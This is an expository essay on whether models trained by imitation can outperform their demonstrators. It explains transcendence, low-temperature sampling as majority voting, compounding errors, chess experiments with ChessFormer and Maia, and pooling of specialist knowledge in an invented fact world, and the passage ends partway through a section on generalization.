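# Whether Models Trained by Imitation Can Exceed the Quality of Their Training Data

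## What imitation copies, and what it would mean to exceed it

Imitation training teaches a machine-learning model to predict what its sources wrote or did next. The only target is what the sources actually did, and nobody scores how good it was. Large language models start out this way, on text that people wrote for their own purposes, and so do many robots, driving systems and game-playing programs. Roboticists call the method behaviour cloning, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats training a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) as a special case of it. The people or programs whose behaviour makes up the data are the demonstrators. Much of the literature calls them "experts", which can mislead, since some of them are quite bad at the task.

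Chess models trained only on the games of weak players have gone on to play better than any of those players, though one would expect a copy to be no better than the original. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, broadly supports that expectation. It describes imitators as generally not designed to outperform their experts, but lists methods intended to do so. Whether the chess results contradict the expectation depends on what "better than the data" means and on what happens to the model after training.

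### From prediction to copying

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens. Training adjusts those probabilities to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the source wrote, averaged over the examples in the data.

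Suppose that 70 percent of the sources complete "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra and 30 percent with Sydney. A model that gives the two answers those same probabilities has an average loss of 0.61 (with natural logarithms). A model that gives Canberra 99 percent and Sydney 1 percent is much closer to the truth, but its average loss is 1.39, because its loss on each text that names Sydney is 4.6. Training therefore pushes the second model back towards 70 percent. The loss favours the right answer only because more of the sources gave it.

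Cross-entropy, the loss that imitation training minimizes, is the sum of two parts: the unpredictability of the sources, which no model can change, and a gap between the model's probabilities and the sources', which is zero only when the two match. A perfect learner therefore reproduces its sources' probabilities exactly, including their mistakes. If the data comes from many demonstrators and doesn't identify them, the learner reproduces their mixture. Drawing an answer from such a model amounts to picking a demonstrator at random and asking that person.

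### Three different bars

Claiming that a model is better than its data requires a reward, which is a number that measures how good an output or its result was. It also requires specifying which part of the data the model is being compared with.

Suppose a model is trained on the papers of a thousand physicists, and a jury can score any paper from 0 to 100. The average paper scores 50. The best physicist averages 75. The best single paper scores 98, and its author may be someone whose other work is unremarkable. A model whose papers average 60 has exceeded the average of its training data but not the best physicist. A model that averages 80 has exceeded the best physicist too, but it may still never write a paper close to the one that scored 98.

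People often confuse these bars, partly because it's easy to compare a model's luckiest output with other people's ordinary ones. A model that averages 50, for example, might produce one paper worth 98 in ten thousand attempts. To exceed the best demonstrator, the model needs a higher average, while a single output can exceed the best single work. In fields where one great result outweighs a hundred decent ones, the best single work may be the bar that matters.

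Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the middle case, beating the best demonstrator, its name and a formal definition. Let f₁, …, fₖ be the policies of k demonstrators, so that fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that demonstrator i gives output y to input x. Let r(x,y) be the reward of that output, and R(f) the average reward of policy f over a set of test inputs. A model with policy m achieves transcendence if

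R(m) > max { R(f₁), …, R(fₖ) }.

The standard a model must exceed depends on the test. A lawyer who is the best demonstrator on a contracts exam may do poorly on an exam that is half cryptography.

### Why plain imitation yields the average

The same paper contains a short proof that plain imitation cannot get there. Suppose each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given input. The perfect learner's policy is then the plain mixture, m(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x). Average reward is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, so the average can move outside:

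R(m) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ max { R(f₁), …, R(fₖ) }.

An average is never larger than its largest member, and the two are equal only when all the demonstrators are equally good.

If a model imitates three demonstrators equally, and they answer 40, 50 and 60 percent of questions correctly, about 100 of every 300 answers it gives will follow each demonstrator. About 150 of the 300 (40 + 50 + 60) will be correct, or 50 percent. The model beats the weakest demonstrator, equals the middle one and falls ten points short of the best. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount.

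In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed this in a controlled test. They invented a world of fictional people and places, had simulated demonstrators write about it with a known share of false facts, and trained the small language model GPT-2 on the text. When they sampled from the model's learned probabilities without adjusting them, its accuracy stayed close to the demonstrators'.

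### The assumptions, and the ways out

The proof is correct, but it assumes a rather special situation: unlimited data, a model that fits the data perfectly, demonstrators mixed equally on every input, and sampling from the learned probabilities without changing them. In every case where a model does beat its sources, at least one of these conditions doesn't hold.

Sampling is the easiest to change, using a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a language model samples as trained. Lowering the temperature is called sharpening, and the usual procedure at a lower temperature T is to raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to sum to one. If three answers have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the leading answer rises to 66 percent at temperature 0.5 and to over 99 percent at 0.1. Close to zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, which turns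 the mixture into a vote among the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a sufficiently low temperature beats the best demonstrator exactly when this vote does.

The vote does not always beat the best demonstrator. Suppose each of the three demonstrators has one fixed answer per question, and they are right or wrong independently of one another. At least two are right on 50 percent of questions, so the vote gets those right. Exactly one is right on another 38 percent. If the other two always share the same wrong answer, the vote gets all of those questions wrong and its accuracy stays at 50 percent. If their wrong answers never coincide, there is a three-way tie, a random pick is right a third of the time, and total accuracy comes to just under 63 percent. So sharpening exceeds the best demonstrator's 60 percent only if their wrong answers differ often enough.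 When most sources share a misconception, a low temperature makes the model repeat it every time.

Equal mixing is the least realistic of the assumptions, since people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, both average 60. If each of them wrote 90 percent of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the mixture faithfully scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84 percent, with no change of temperature at all. This is pooling. For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that it requires

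E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r_a and r_b are their expected rewards on an input, g_a and g_b are the shares of the data on that input that each supplied, and E is the average over the test. In words, whoever is better on a topic should tend to be the one who wrote more about it. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. To beat the better of the two, the left-hand side has to exceed the gap between their overall averages, which is zero in the example only because the two are equally good overall.

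Conditioning is another way to shift the mixture. If the training data carry labels such as "high rating", a perfect learner reproduces a separate mixture for each label, and a user can ask for the highly rated one. When the labels apply to individual works, conditioning can in principle raise a model above the best demonstrator's average, because the label excludes that demonstrator's weaker works. Exceeding the best single work is harder, since the model has to extrapolate to a result that no example shows. Zhang and colleagues cite the Decision Transformer, a model trained on sequences labelled with the reward they earned, as a case in which asking for a higher reward gave better performance than the best sequence in the data.

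All of these methods rearrange what the demonstrators already supplied. Even when training uses reward as a label, the label only describes work the demonstrators had already done. Reinforcement learning adds information that no demonstrator had, because the model acts and is trained on the measured results. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, think this step is unavoidable, and write that imitation of humans in isolation "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. They give the example that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. Getting past each stage took experiments. The argument is persuasive for knowledge that no source holds, but much less so where the sources hold the pieces and make different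 mistakes. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe their own result as the removal of errors, and not as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

The remaining conditions are unlimited data and perfect fit, and their absence can help the learner as well as hurt it. A model that cannot memorise everything has to find regularities, which may let it answer questions that no demonstrator could, for instance by combining a fact that only one of them knew with a fact that only another knew. But a real model also makes errors that its sources did not make, and these can lower its quality below their average.

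### How an imitator falls below its sources

A model that perfectly imitates flawed work reproduces the flaws, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out. Imperfect imitation adds another problem when the task takes many steps. Ross and Bagnell observed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that a learned policy influences the situations it meets next. For example, a car trained to copy a good driver may drift slightly towards the kerb. The driver never drove that close, so the data contain no example of how to steer back, and the car's next action is likely to be worse.

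*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the resulting bound. If a policy errs with probability ε in the situations its demonstrator meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. The bound is T²ε rather than Tε because an early mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step, so a longer task has both more chances for a first mistake and more steps for it to affect. The paper cites an example in which each output depends on the one before. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a sequence of 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 if every step starts from a correct predecessor. When the model has to build on its own outputs, the paper's formula gives about 4.7.

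The damage is much smaller when mistakes are easy to undo. It grows only in proportion to T if the demonstrator could get back on course within a few steps and the learner rarely errs in the situations it reaches by itself. An algorithm called DAgger aims for this. It lets the learner act, asks the demonstrator what the right action would have been in each situation the learner reached, adds those answers to the data and trains again. This requires a demonstrator on call, so it is not much use for a model trained on the writings of millions of strangers.

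Theorists have since seemed to disagree about how bad the problem is. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can interact with the demonstrator during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that ordinary imitation with the logarithmic loss, the kind used for language models, need not get worse with length, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the model can represent its demonstrator. If reward instead accrues at every step, the lost reward grows linearly with length. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) compares the older and newer bounds for predictable demonstrators. With n demonstrations of H steps each, the older bound is of order H²/n and the newer one is of order H·log|Π|/n,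 where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The pessimistic one allows the right action in each situation to be unrelated to the right action in every other, so that learning one step teaches nothing about the next. Foster and colleagues assume that a single rule, from a limited set, governs all the steps, which seems to describe language better because its grammar and facts are shared across steps. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall relative to the demonstrator did not grow with the length of the task, consistent with the theory. Simplified tests on text gave similar, though less clean, results.

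The more doubtful assumption is that the model can represent its source at all. No model of limited size captures everyone who writes on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors do grow with length when the model cannot represent its source, partly because of the training objective. Even when the model could express a good approximation, next-token prediction can settle on a worse one. Any objective that adds up losses token by token has this weakness. A different estimator avoids it in principle but takes far too much computation to use. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives related cases in which fitting the demonstrator's probabilities fails to earn the demonstrator's reward, although another way of learning from the same examples succeeds.

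Imitation errors can grow much faster in robots than in text models. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that naturally damp small disturbances. For discrete choices such as words or chess moves, errors grow at most polynomially. The paper also finds that sufficiently varied demonstrations keep the errors in check, presumably because some of them include the situations that an imitator's mistakes lead to.

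*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) reports this effect in a model that generates streams of stock-market messages. Over 500 messages, the output's divergence from real data grew 3.1-fold from the first 25 messages to the last 25. Further imitation training did not slow this growth, but training against a critic that judged whole sequences cut it by 26 percent.

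*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a task that requires no planning and no knowledge from training. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, and at every turn it looks up one word and adds its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. A model that stayed 99 percent accurate per turn would have an even chance of reaching about turn 69 without a mistake. The best model in that comparison, the largest Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, fell below even odds within 15 turns.

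Accuracy fell over successive turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on later ones. Larger models handled long records better, but the planted errors still made them less accurate. This looks like a result of imitation, since the most likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such training may shift a model from continuing the text towards getting the task right, but they also note that the input to these models no longer includes their reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting the earlier turns helped the ordinary models too, so some of the benefit may come just from removing old mistakes.

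## Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

Maia is a family of neural networks trained to imitate human chess players. Its makers trained nine versions on games from Lichess, a free chess site, each on players near one rating, from 1100 to 1900. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version plays above the level of the players it learned from. One might expect an imitator to play worse than its sources, because a chess game lasts dozens of moves and errors accumulate over long tasks.

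A chess rating is calculated from a player's results, and the gap between two ratings predicts the score. With a win worth one point and a draw half a point, a player rated 200 higher than their opponent should score about 76 of every 100 points. The average Lichess player has a rating of around 1500, and 2500 is grandmaster level. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the Maia model trained on 1100-rated players had a rating of 1487 in blitz, a fast form of the game.

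Anderson and colleagues compare playing this Maia to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose idiosyncratic mistakes average out. Averaging alone can't explain why the model outplays those players. A model that samples its moves from the distribution it learned earns only the average reward of its sources, so a committee helps only if it votes. Zhang and colleagues, inspired by Maia, tested whether voting explains the effect.

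### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained three 50-million-parameter transformers, which they called ChessFormer. (The *Chessformer* of 2026 is a different model.) Their data came from the Lichess archive for January to October 2023, about a billion games. Each model trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The demonstrators are individual players, so a model that plays above its cap has outperformed its best demonstrator, which is the definition of transcendence.

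The models learned chess by predicting the next character in transcripts of games written in standard notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). They were never shown a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The transcripts included the result of each game but no judgement of any move. A model could write an illegal move, but it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal one in five attempts.

The team rated each model by having it play 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, at each of three weakened settings. They repeated this at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 1.5, a model's play is more random than the games in its training data.

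At temperature 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper also gives a figure nearer 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. Both models exceeded the rating caps on their training data, but only at low temperatures. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap.

These differences are large. The weakest Stockfish setting had a rating of 1552. By the usual rating formula, a 1000-rated player would score about 4 points in 100 games against it, and a 1450-rated player about 36. For ChessFormer 1300, the formula gives about 19 points at its cap of 1300 and 43 at a rating of 1500.

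### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose 40 percent of players would find the good move in some position, and the other 60 percent would split evenly among three blunders. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the good move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.2. At temperature 1, it blunders six times out of ten.

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability, which gives 0.16 for the good move and 0.04 for each blunder. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the good move has a probability of 0.16/0.28, or 57 percent. At temperature 0.1, the good move goes from twice as likely as any one blunder to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely, and the model plays it 99.7 percent of the time.

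The good move wins this vote without a majority. Most of the players would have gone wrong, but they disagreed about how. If all of them had fallen for the same trap, the blunder would start at 0.6 and lowering the temperature would make things worse:

| Temperature | Good move, if the 60% split over three blunders | Good move, if the 60% share one blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 46% | 37% |
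| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |

Two of the propositions in Zhang and colleagues describe cases where the vote is certain to work. One concerns a single noisy demonstrator, who plays a completely random move with probability ρ and otherwise the best one. If f* is perfect play and |Y| is the number of possible moves, this player's policy is

f(y|x) = ρ/|Y| + (1 − ρ) f*(y|x).

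Suppose a player has 30 possible moves, one of them best, and moves at random with probability ρ = 0.9, otherwise playing the best move. The best move then has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13, against 0.03 for each of the others. At a low enough temperature, a model that learned from this player makes almost no mistakes.

The other proposition concerns demonstrators who each play perfectly in a different kind of position and at random in the rest. With ten such players and 30 possible moves, the arithmetic is the same. The one player who understands the position contributes 0.1 to the probability of the best move, and the other nine spread their 0.9 evenly over all 30 moves. The best move therefore gets 0.13 and every other move gets 0.03, because the nine random players don't favor any one move. The result requires a test with at least two kinds of position, since otherwise one specialist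 would already be perfect on it.

Both proofs assume that errors are spread evenly across every wrong move, but people's errors aren't. A synthetic experiment in the same paper is slightly more realistic. Five simulated labellers sorted random data into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the true rule, so each made its own systematic errors. A model trained on their pooled labels outperformed the best labeller when the labellers differed enough and the temperature was low. But the researchers drew each labeller's deviation from the rule independently, which again kept the labellers from sharing the same systematic errors.

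The paper's formal definition of temperature applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves, while the usual definition applies it to their logarithms. At temperature 1, the paper's formula would turn the 40 percent in the example into 29 percent. The theorems still hold, because both definitions lead to choosing the most probable move as the temperature approaches zero.

A bigger difference between the theory and chess is that the theory assumes every demonstrator answers every input. In chess, nearly every position after about move 15 is new, so the data doesn't contain many players' moves for the same position. The model has to predict from similar positions what players would probably do, and the vote is among those predictions. Zhang and colleagues supported the idea that the model can do this by mapping its internal representations, which they found reflect which side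 is winning. That is suggestive, but the stronger evidence is how well the two models played in positions nobody had reached before.

### Where the extra strength comes from

A weak player can play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one terrible move. If the vote works by removing such moves, the benefit should be concentrated in a few positions.

Zhang and colleagues checked this with 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish setting. At each of the model's turns, about 38 per game, they sampled 100 alternative moves from it at temperature 1. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move, so they could compare the two temperatures in the same positions.

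| Temperature | Mean estimated chance of winning | Stockfish's top move | One of its top three | One of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The mean gain from the lowest temperature was 2.15 percentage points per move. The temperature made little difference in many positions, but in some the gain was over five points. In one of the paper's examples, Black has only one move that avoids a heavy loss of material, and lowering the temperature shifts nearly all of the probability onto that move. This fits the idea that the model gains by avoiding serious mistakes.

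Even at its best, the model picked Stockfish's top move less than a third of the time. It could still outplay people rated 1000 just by avoiding the mistakes that lost them most of their games.

The same researchers also found that language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. This is weaker evidence than the chess result. It compares each model with itself at a higher temperature, so it doesn't show that any model surpassed the people whose writing it learned from.

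### Why the third model stopped at its cap

ChessFormer 1500 had the same design and low temperature but did not outplay the best players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not diverse enough. They write that a 1000-rated player can be seen as a noisy 1500-rated player, but that a 1500-rated player is not a noisy 2000-rated one. Presumably weaker players often make mistakes that most of their peers would avoid, while a 1500-rated player's remaining errors come from gaps in understanding that the whole group shares.

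They measured diversity by the normalised entropy of the moves that players chose in a position:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂ n,

where p(y) is the share of players who chose move y and n is the number of legal moves. It is 0 when everybody plays the same move and 1 when the choices are spread evenly over all legal moves. The 40-20-20-20 position above scores 0.39 if there are 30 legal moves. From a million games per dataset, the team kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which left roughly 2,700 to 3,200 positions for each. The average entropy was highest for players under 1000, lower for those under 1300 and lowest for those under 1500.

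The trend is in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weak. Positions that occur this often are mostly from openings, with some from endgames, whereas many decisive blunders happen in the middlegame. Entropy also rises equally whether players divide evenly between two excellent openings or two bad ones, but a vote helps only when players' errors are scattered. With just three datasets, almost anything that changes with the cap would fit the trend.

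Maia's results are also evidence against a general barrier at 1500. If every version plays above its training level, as its developers report, then so do the versions trained on 1500-rated and 1900-rated players, each of which learned from a narrow band of skill. But Maia is given the board position and ChessFormer isn't, so perhaps the barrier was specific to ChessFormer. All three ChessFormer models ended up near 1500, which is consistent with a shared limit.

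Later matches make size and format less likely causes of that ceiling. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, tested ChessFormer 1500 alongside Chess-GPT, a model of the same size that also reads games one character at a time. Chess-GPT was about 140 points stronger, but the comparison doesn't show whether the difference came from the games the models learned from or from how they were trained. The diversity explanation may still be right, but nobody seems to have tested it in isolation.

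Imitation clearly falls short at higher ratings. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, put an imitation model called Allie on Lichess, where several versions of it and Maia played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. One version drew its moves at temperature 1 and tried to match its opponent's rating. It performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, close to what the averaging argument predicts for a faithful copy, but at only 2136 against players rated about 2500. Another version always played the most probable move for a 2500-rated player and performed at 2260 against the same level of opponent. Removing the randomness added roughly 120 points but left the model 240 points below the players it was imitating.

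Part of the problem must be that the model fails to copy strong players. They calculate variations before they move, and a network that answers in one pass has to estimate the result without calculating. When the researchers let Allie look ahead, searching longer where it predicted that a human would think longer, it performed at a rating of 2528. The search relied on Allie's predictions of who would win, which it had learned entirely from human games. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, that in chess and Go a search kept close to the imitated policy was stronger than the policy alone and better at predicting human moves.

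Copying an even better player doesn't fix this. Badanin fine-tuned a model on 17,561 games by Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated player in the world. Its rating on an engine scale rose from 1890 to 1903, well within the margin of error.

### How far to trust the ratings

The ChessFormers' ratings come from games between chess programs. Zhang and colleagues first rated each Stockfish setting by having it play three Maia bots on Lichess, with margins of 45 to 59 points. They then rated ChessFormer by its results against Stockfish. No ChessFormer in the experiment played people rated 1000 or 1300, and even the weakest opponent was about 550 points above the lowest rating cap.

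Such ratings depend a good deal on the opponents. When Badanin had the released ChessFormer 1500 play 1,000 games against a limited Stockfish, it earned a rating of 1733. When he fitted ratings to all 64,746 games among the 20 players in his study, its rating fell to 1642, while that of Maia-2, a successor to Maia, rose from 1657 to 1814. ChessFormer therefore rates higher than Maia-2 on the Stockfish games alone but clearly lower on all the games.

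The 1733 doesn't show that ChessFormer 1500 beat its cap, because Badanin's scale is calibrated against an engine and doesn't correspond to Lichess ratings. He also restricted the model to legal moves, whereas in the original experiment it could lose by failing to find one. His ratings differed from the original ones by about 90 points for one model and 160 for the other, which gives a rough idea of how far a rating can shift. The effect was even larger in the Allie study, which used human opponents. The version that always played its most probable move performed at 1799 against weak players and 2260 against strong ones.

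Human ratings also depend on factors that have little to do with choosing moves, such as time. Badanin notes that 24.5 percent of blitz games on Lichess end because a player runs out of time. Those losses lower a person's rating, but a program that moves almost instantly avoids them. This could make a model look better than its sources even if its moves were no better. But the model has this advantage at every temperature, so it can't explain why lowering the temperature makes the model stronger.

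ChessFormer 1000 exceeded its rating cap by 450 to 500 points. A calibration error that large seems unlikely, especially since Maia, trained on games by similar players, reached a similar rating in ordinary play on Lichess. ChessFormer 1300's 200-point margin is less certain. Badanin didn't test either of these ChessFormer models, and games against people rated near the caps would be a more direct check.

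### Mistakes that players share

According to Abreu and colleagues, voting helps only if errors are uncorrelated. Chess players' errors are only partly uncorrelated.

Anderson and colleagues report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. If Maia always played its most probable move, it would repeat those blunders in the same positions. A vote could remove only the remaining mistakes.

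Players of similar strength also tend to play alike. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the original Maia paper, found that each version of Maia best predicted the moves of players rated close to those it had trained on. Players rated 1100 must therefore typically make some moves that players rated 1900 do not. Some habits are more widespread. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for documented human biases in Maia's choices, including a preference for moves taught as rules in chess clubs, and found most of them. One exception was the tendency to overlook backward moves.

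The most direct evidence comes from Maia-2, which predicts moves for whatever rating the user enters. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which its most probable move at the lowest setting is a blunder, meaning it cuts the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. At higher settings the same network chooses the best move, so it blunders at the lowest setting because it is predicting weak players' moves, not because it can't find better ones. Lowering the temperature at that setting would make the blunder more likely in each of these positions. The researchers picked the positions for this pattern, so the count doesn't show how common it is.

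Taking the most common answer from several attempts can also improve a model's accuracy. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to mark the right move on a picture of a chess puzzle. A single attempt was correct 56.0 percent of the time, and voting across several attempts raised this to 63.8 percent. But at least one of eight attempts was correct in 85.4 percent of the puzzles. The model could often produce the right move even when that move wasn't its most common answer, and voting can't fix this. Because the model had learned from correct solutions, the errors that voting removed came from the model and not from its training data.

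Voting can also suppress a good idea that is rare. Suppose that in some position 60 percent of players choose a decent move, 5 percent see a brilliant sacrifice, and the rest choose various bad moves. At temperature 1, a model that matches these frequencies plays the sacrifice once in 20 tries. At temperature 0.1, the decent move is 12¹⁰, or about 60 billion, times as likely as the sacrifice, so the model almost never plays the sacrifice. A low temperature can therefore raise a model's average above the best demonstrator's while making the model less likely to match the best individual work in its training data.

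Zhang and colleagues likewise claim only to have removed errors, not to have shown new abstract reasoning. Their models played better over whole games than every player in the data, but at each turn they chose a move that they predicted many of those players would make.

### A teacher stronger than any human

Other chess transformers play far better than ChessFormer, but they aren't examples of models outplaying the players they learned from. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 270 million parameters that reached grandmaster level against people without searching ahead. They took only the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess, and used Stockfish to generate the targets the models learned to predict.

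The ChessBench dataset contains 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, one for every legal move in each of its positions. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each estimate, which would have taken one machine about 8,864 days in total. The network receives a position and a legal move and predicts which of 128 ranges Stockfish's estimate falls in. To play, it evaluates all the legal moves and chooses the one with the highest expected value.

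Against other programs, the largest model earned a rating of 2299, while its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move, earned 2713. The model had a higher blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess, but it earned that against humans, so the rating is not directly comparable to Stockfish's. On a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, the model solved 95.4 percent and Stockfish solved 99.8 percent.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap of almost 600 points between the student's two ratings. First, the model sometimes plays indecisively in won positions, and programs play on where people would usually resign. Second, people and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Third, programs may exploit the model's occasional tactical mistakes more than people do.

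These models therefore do not meet the definition of transcendence. They beat the people whose games supplied the positions, but their only demonstrator was Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues write that this kind of training is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", meaning the program that supplies the answers.

The teacher, Stockfish, also provided a value for every legal move, which is much more information than examples of good moves. In tests, a smaller network solved 83.3 percent of puzzles when it learned these values, but 65.7 percent when it learned only Stockfish's chosen move. Further tests suggested that the difference was largely due to the far greater number of training examples that the values provide per position.

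Badanin rated both kinds of model on one scale, using the results of every game in his matches. ChessFormer 1500 was rated 1642, and the smallest of the Stockfish-trained transformers was rated 2321, even though it has only 9 million parameters and ChessFormer has 50 million. The smaller model has the advantage of receiving the board position directly, but given its size, its lead of nearly 700 points probably comes mostly from the quality of its teacher.

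## Models that pool specialists or learn from a weaker teacher

A vote among chess players helps only if their mistakes differ, but people writing outside their own field often repeat the same misconceptions. A model can still do better than any of them if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. They distinguish it from skill denoising (the voting effect in the chess models) and from skill generalization, where a model combines what several demonstrators knew to answer a question that none of them could.

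### The lawyer and the cryptographer

The lawyer and the cryptographer described earlier are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent of the time outside it, so each averages 60 percent across the two fields. If each specialist wrote 80 percent of the text on their own field, a model that samples answers in the same proportions as its training text is right 78 percent of the time, 18 points more than either person.

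To see where the 18 points come from, compare the model with the lawyer (a). Whenever the model reproduces the lawyer's text, the two do equally well, so any difference comes from the share g_b that the cryptographer (b) wrote:

R(m) − R(a) = E[g_b (r_b − r_a)].

On contract questions this is 0.2 × (30 − 90) = −12 points, and on cryptography questions it is 0.8 × (90 − 30) = +48 points, for an average of +18. Beating the cryptographer requires the same inequality with the roles swapped. Adding the two inequalities gives the pooling condition, E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0. In both fields, the specialist leads by 0.6 in both accuracy and share of the text, so the product is 0.36 and the condition holds. If both people wrote equally about everything, the product would be zero and the model's accuracy would be 60 percent. If each specialist wrote only 20 percent of the text on their own subject,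 its accuracy would be 42 percent.

The averaging result does not apply here because its proof gives every demonstrator the same weight on every question, while these weights change with the question. The model is still worse than the lawyer on contracts (78 percent against 90) and worse than the cryptographer on ciphers. But each person loses far more accuracy outside their own field than the model loses inside it. Zhang and colleagues had noted that unequal weights might make transcendence possible, but left the analysis for later.

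Lowering the temperature can add to the gain. If each person always gives the same answer to the same question, the most common answer is always the specialist's, and the model's accuracy rises from 78 to 90 percent.

### Experiments in an invented world

It's hard to test any of this on real text, because nobody knows exactly what each author knew. Abreu and colleagues built their fictional world by taking a graph of facts based on Wikidata, an open database, and having a language model replace the names. The world has about 25,000 entities, 39 types of relation and 54,500 facts. Each simulated demonstrator had a private copy of the graph in which some facts were wrong, with one entity swapped for another of the same type. After training on the demonstrators' paragraphs, GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is". It could not have learned the answers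 in pre-training, its earlier training on general text.

In the denoising experiment, the demonstrators each knew the same share of the facts and made errors independently. With 100 demonstrators who each knew 20 percent, the model completed over 80 percent of the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. For each fact, about 20 demonstrators knew the correct answer, and it was usually the most common one because the other 80 gave scattered answers.

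For selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each demonstrator a separate accuracy s for every cluster. Overall, each demonstrator knew just 1 percent of the facts in one version of the experiment and 10 percent in another. A setting α controlled how closely they kept to their own subjects. When describing an entity, a demonstrator included a fact with probability

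αs + (1 − α).

Demonstrators never write about a cluster they know nothing about when α = 1, but they include a fifth of the facts about such clusters when α = 0.8. With enough demonstrators, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect at both levels of knowledge, and it rose as α went from 0.8 to 1.

The result shows that a model can pool very narrow specialists, but voting probably helped. Suppose 100 demonstrators each know 1 percent of the clusters completely and nothing about the others. At α = 0.8, the one demonstrator who knows a cluster writes about it five times as often as each of the 99 who don't, so only about 5 percent of the statements about that cluster are correct. The right answer can still be the most common one because the researchers drew the wrong answers at random. If the 99 shared a misconception, as non-specialists often do, they would easily outvote the specialist. For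 selection to work without voting, specialists would have to write a much larger share of the text.

### Questions that no single demonstrator could answer

The generalization experiment used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. Each demonstrator covered one cluster of facts and made no mistakes. Answering the test questions required combining two facts from different clusters. For example, working out who governs the place where Glimmerhold died could require the place from one demonstrator and its ruler from another.

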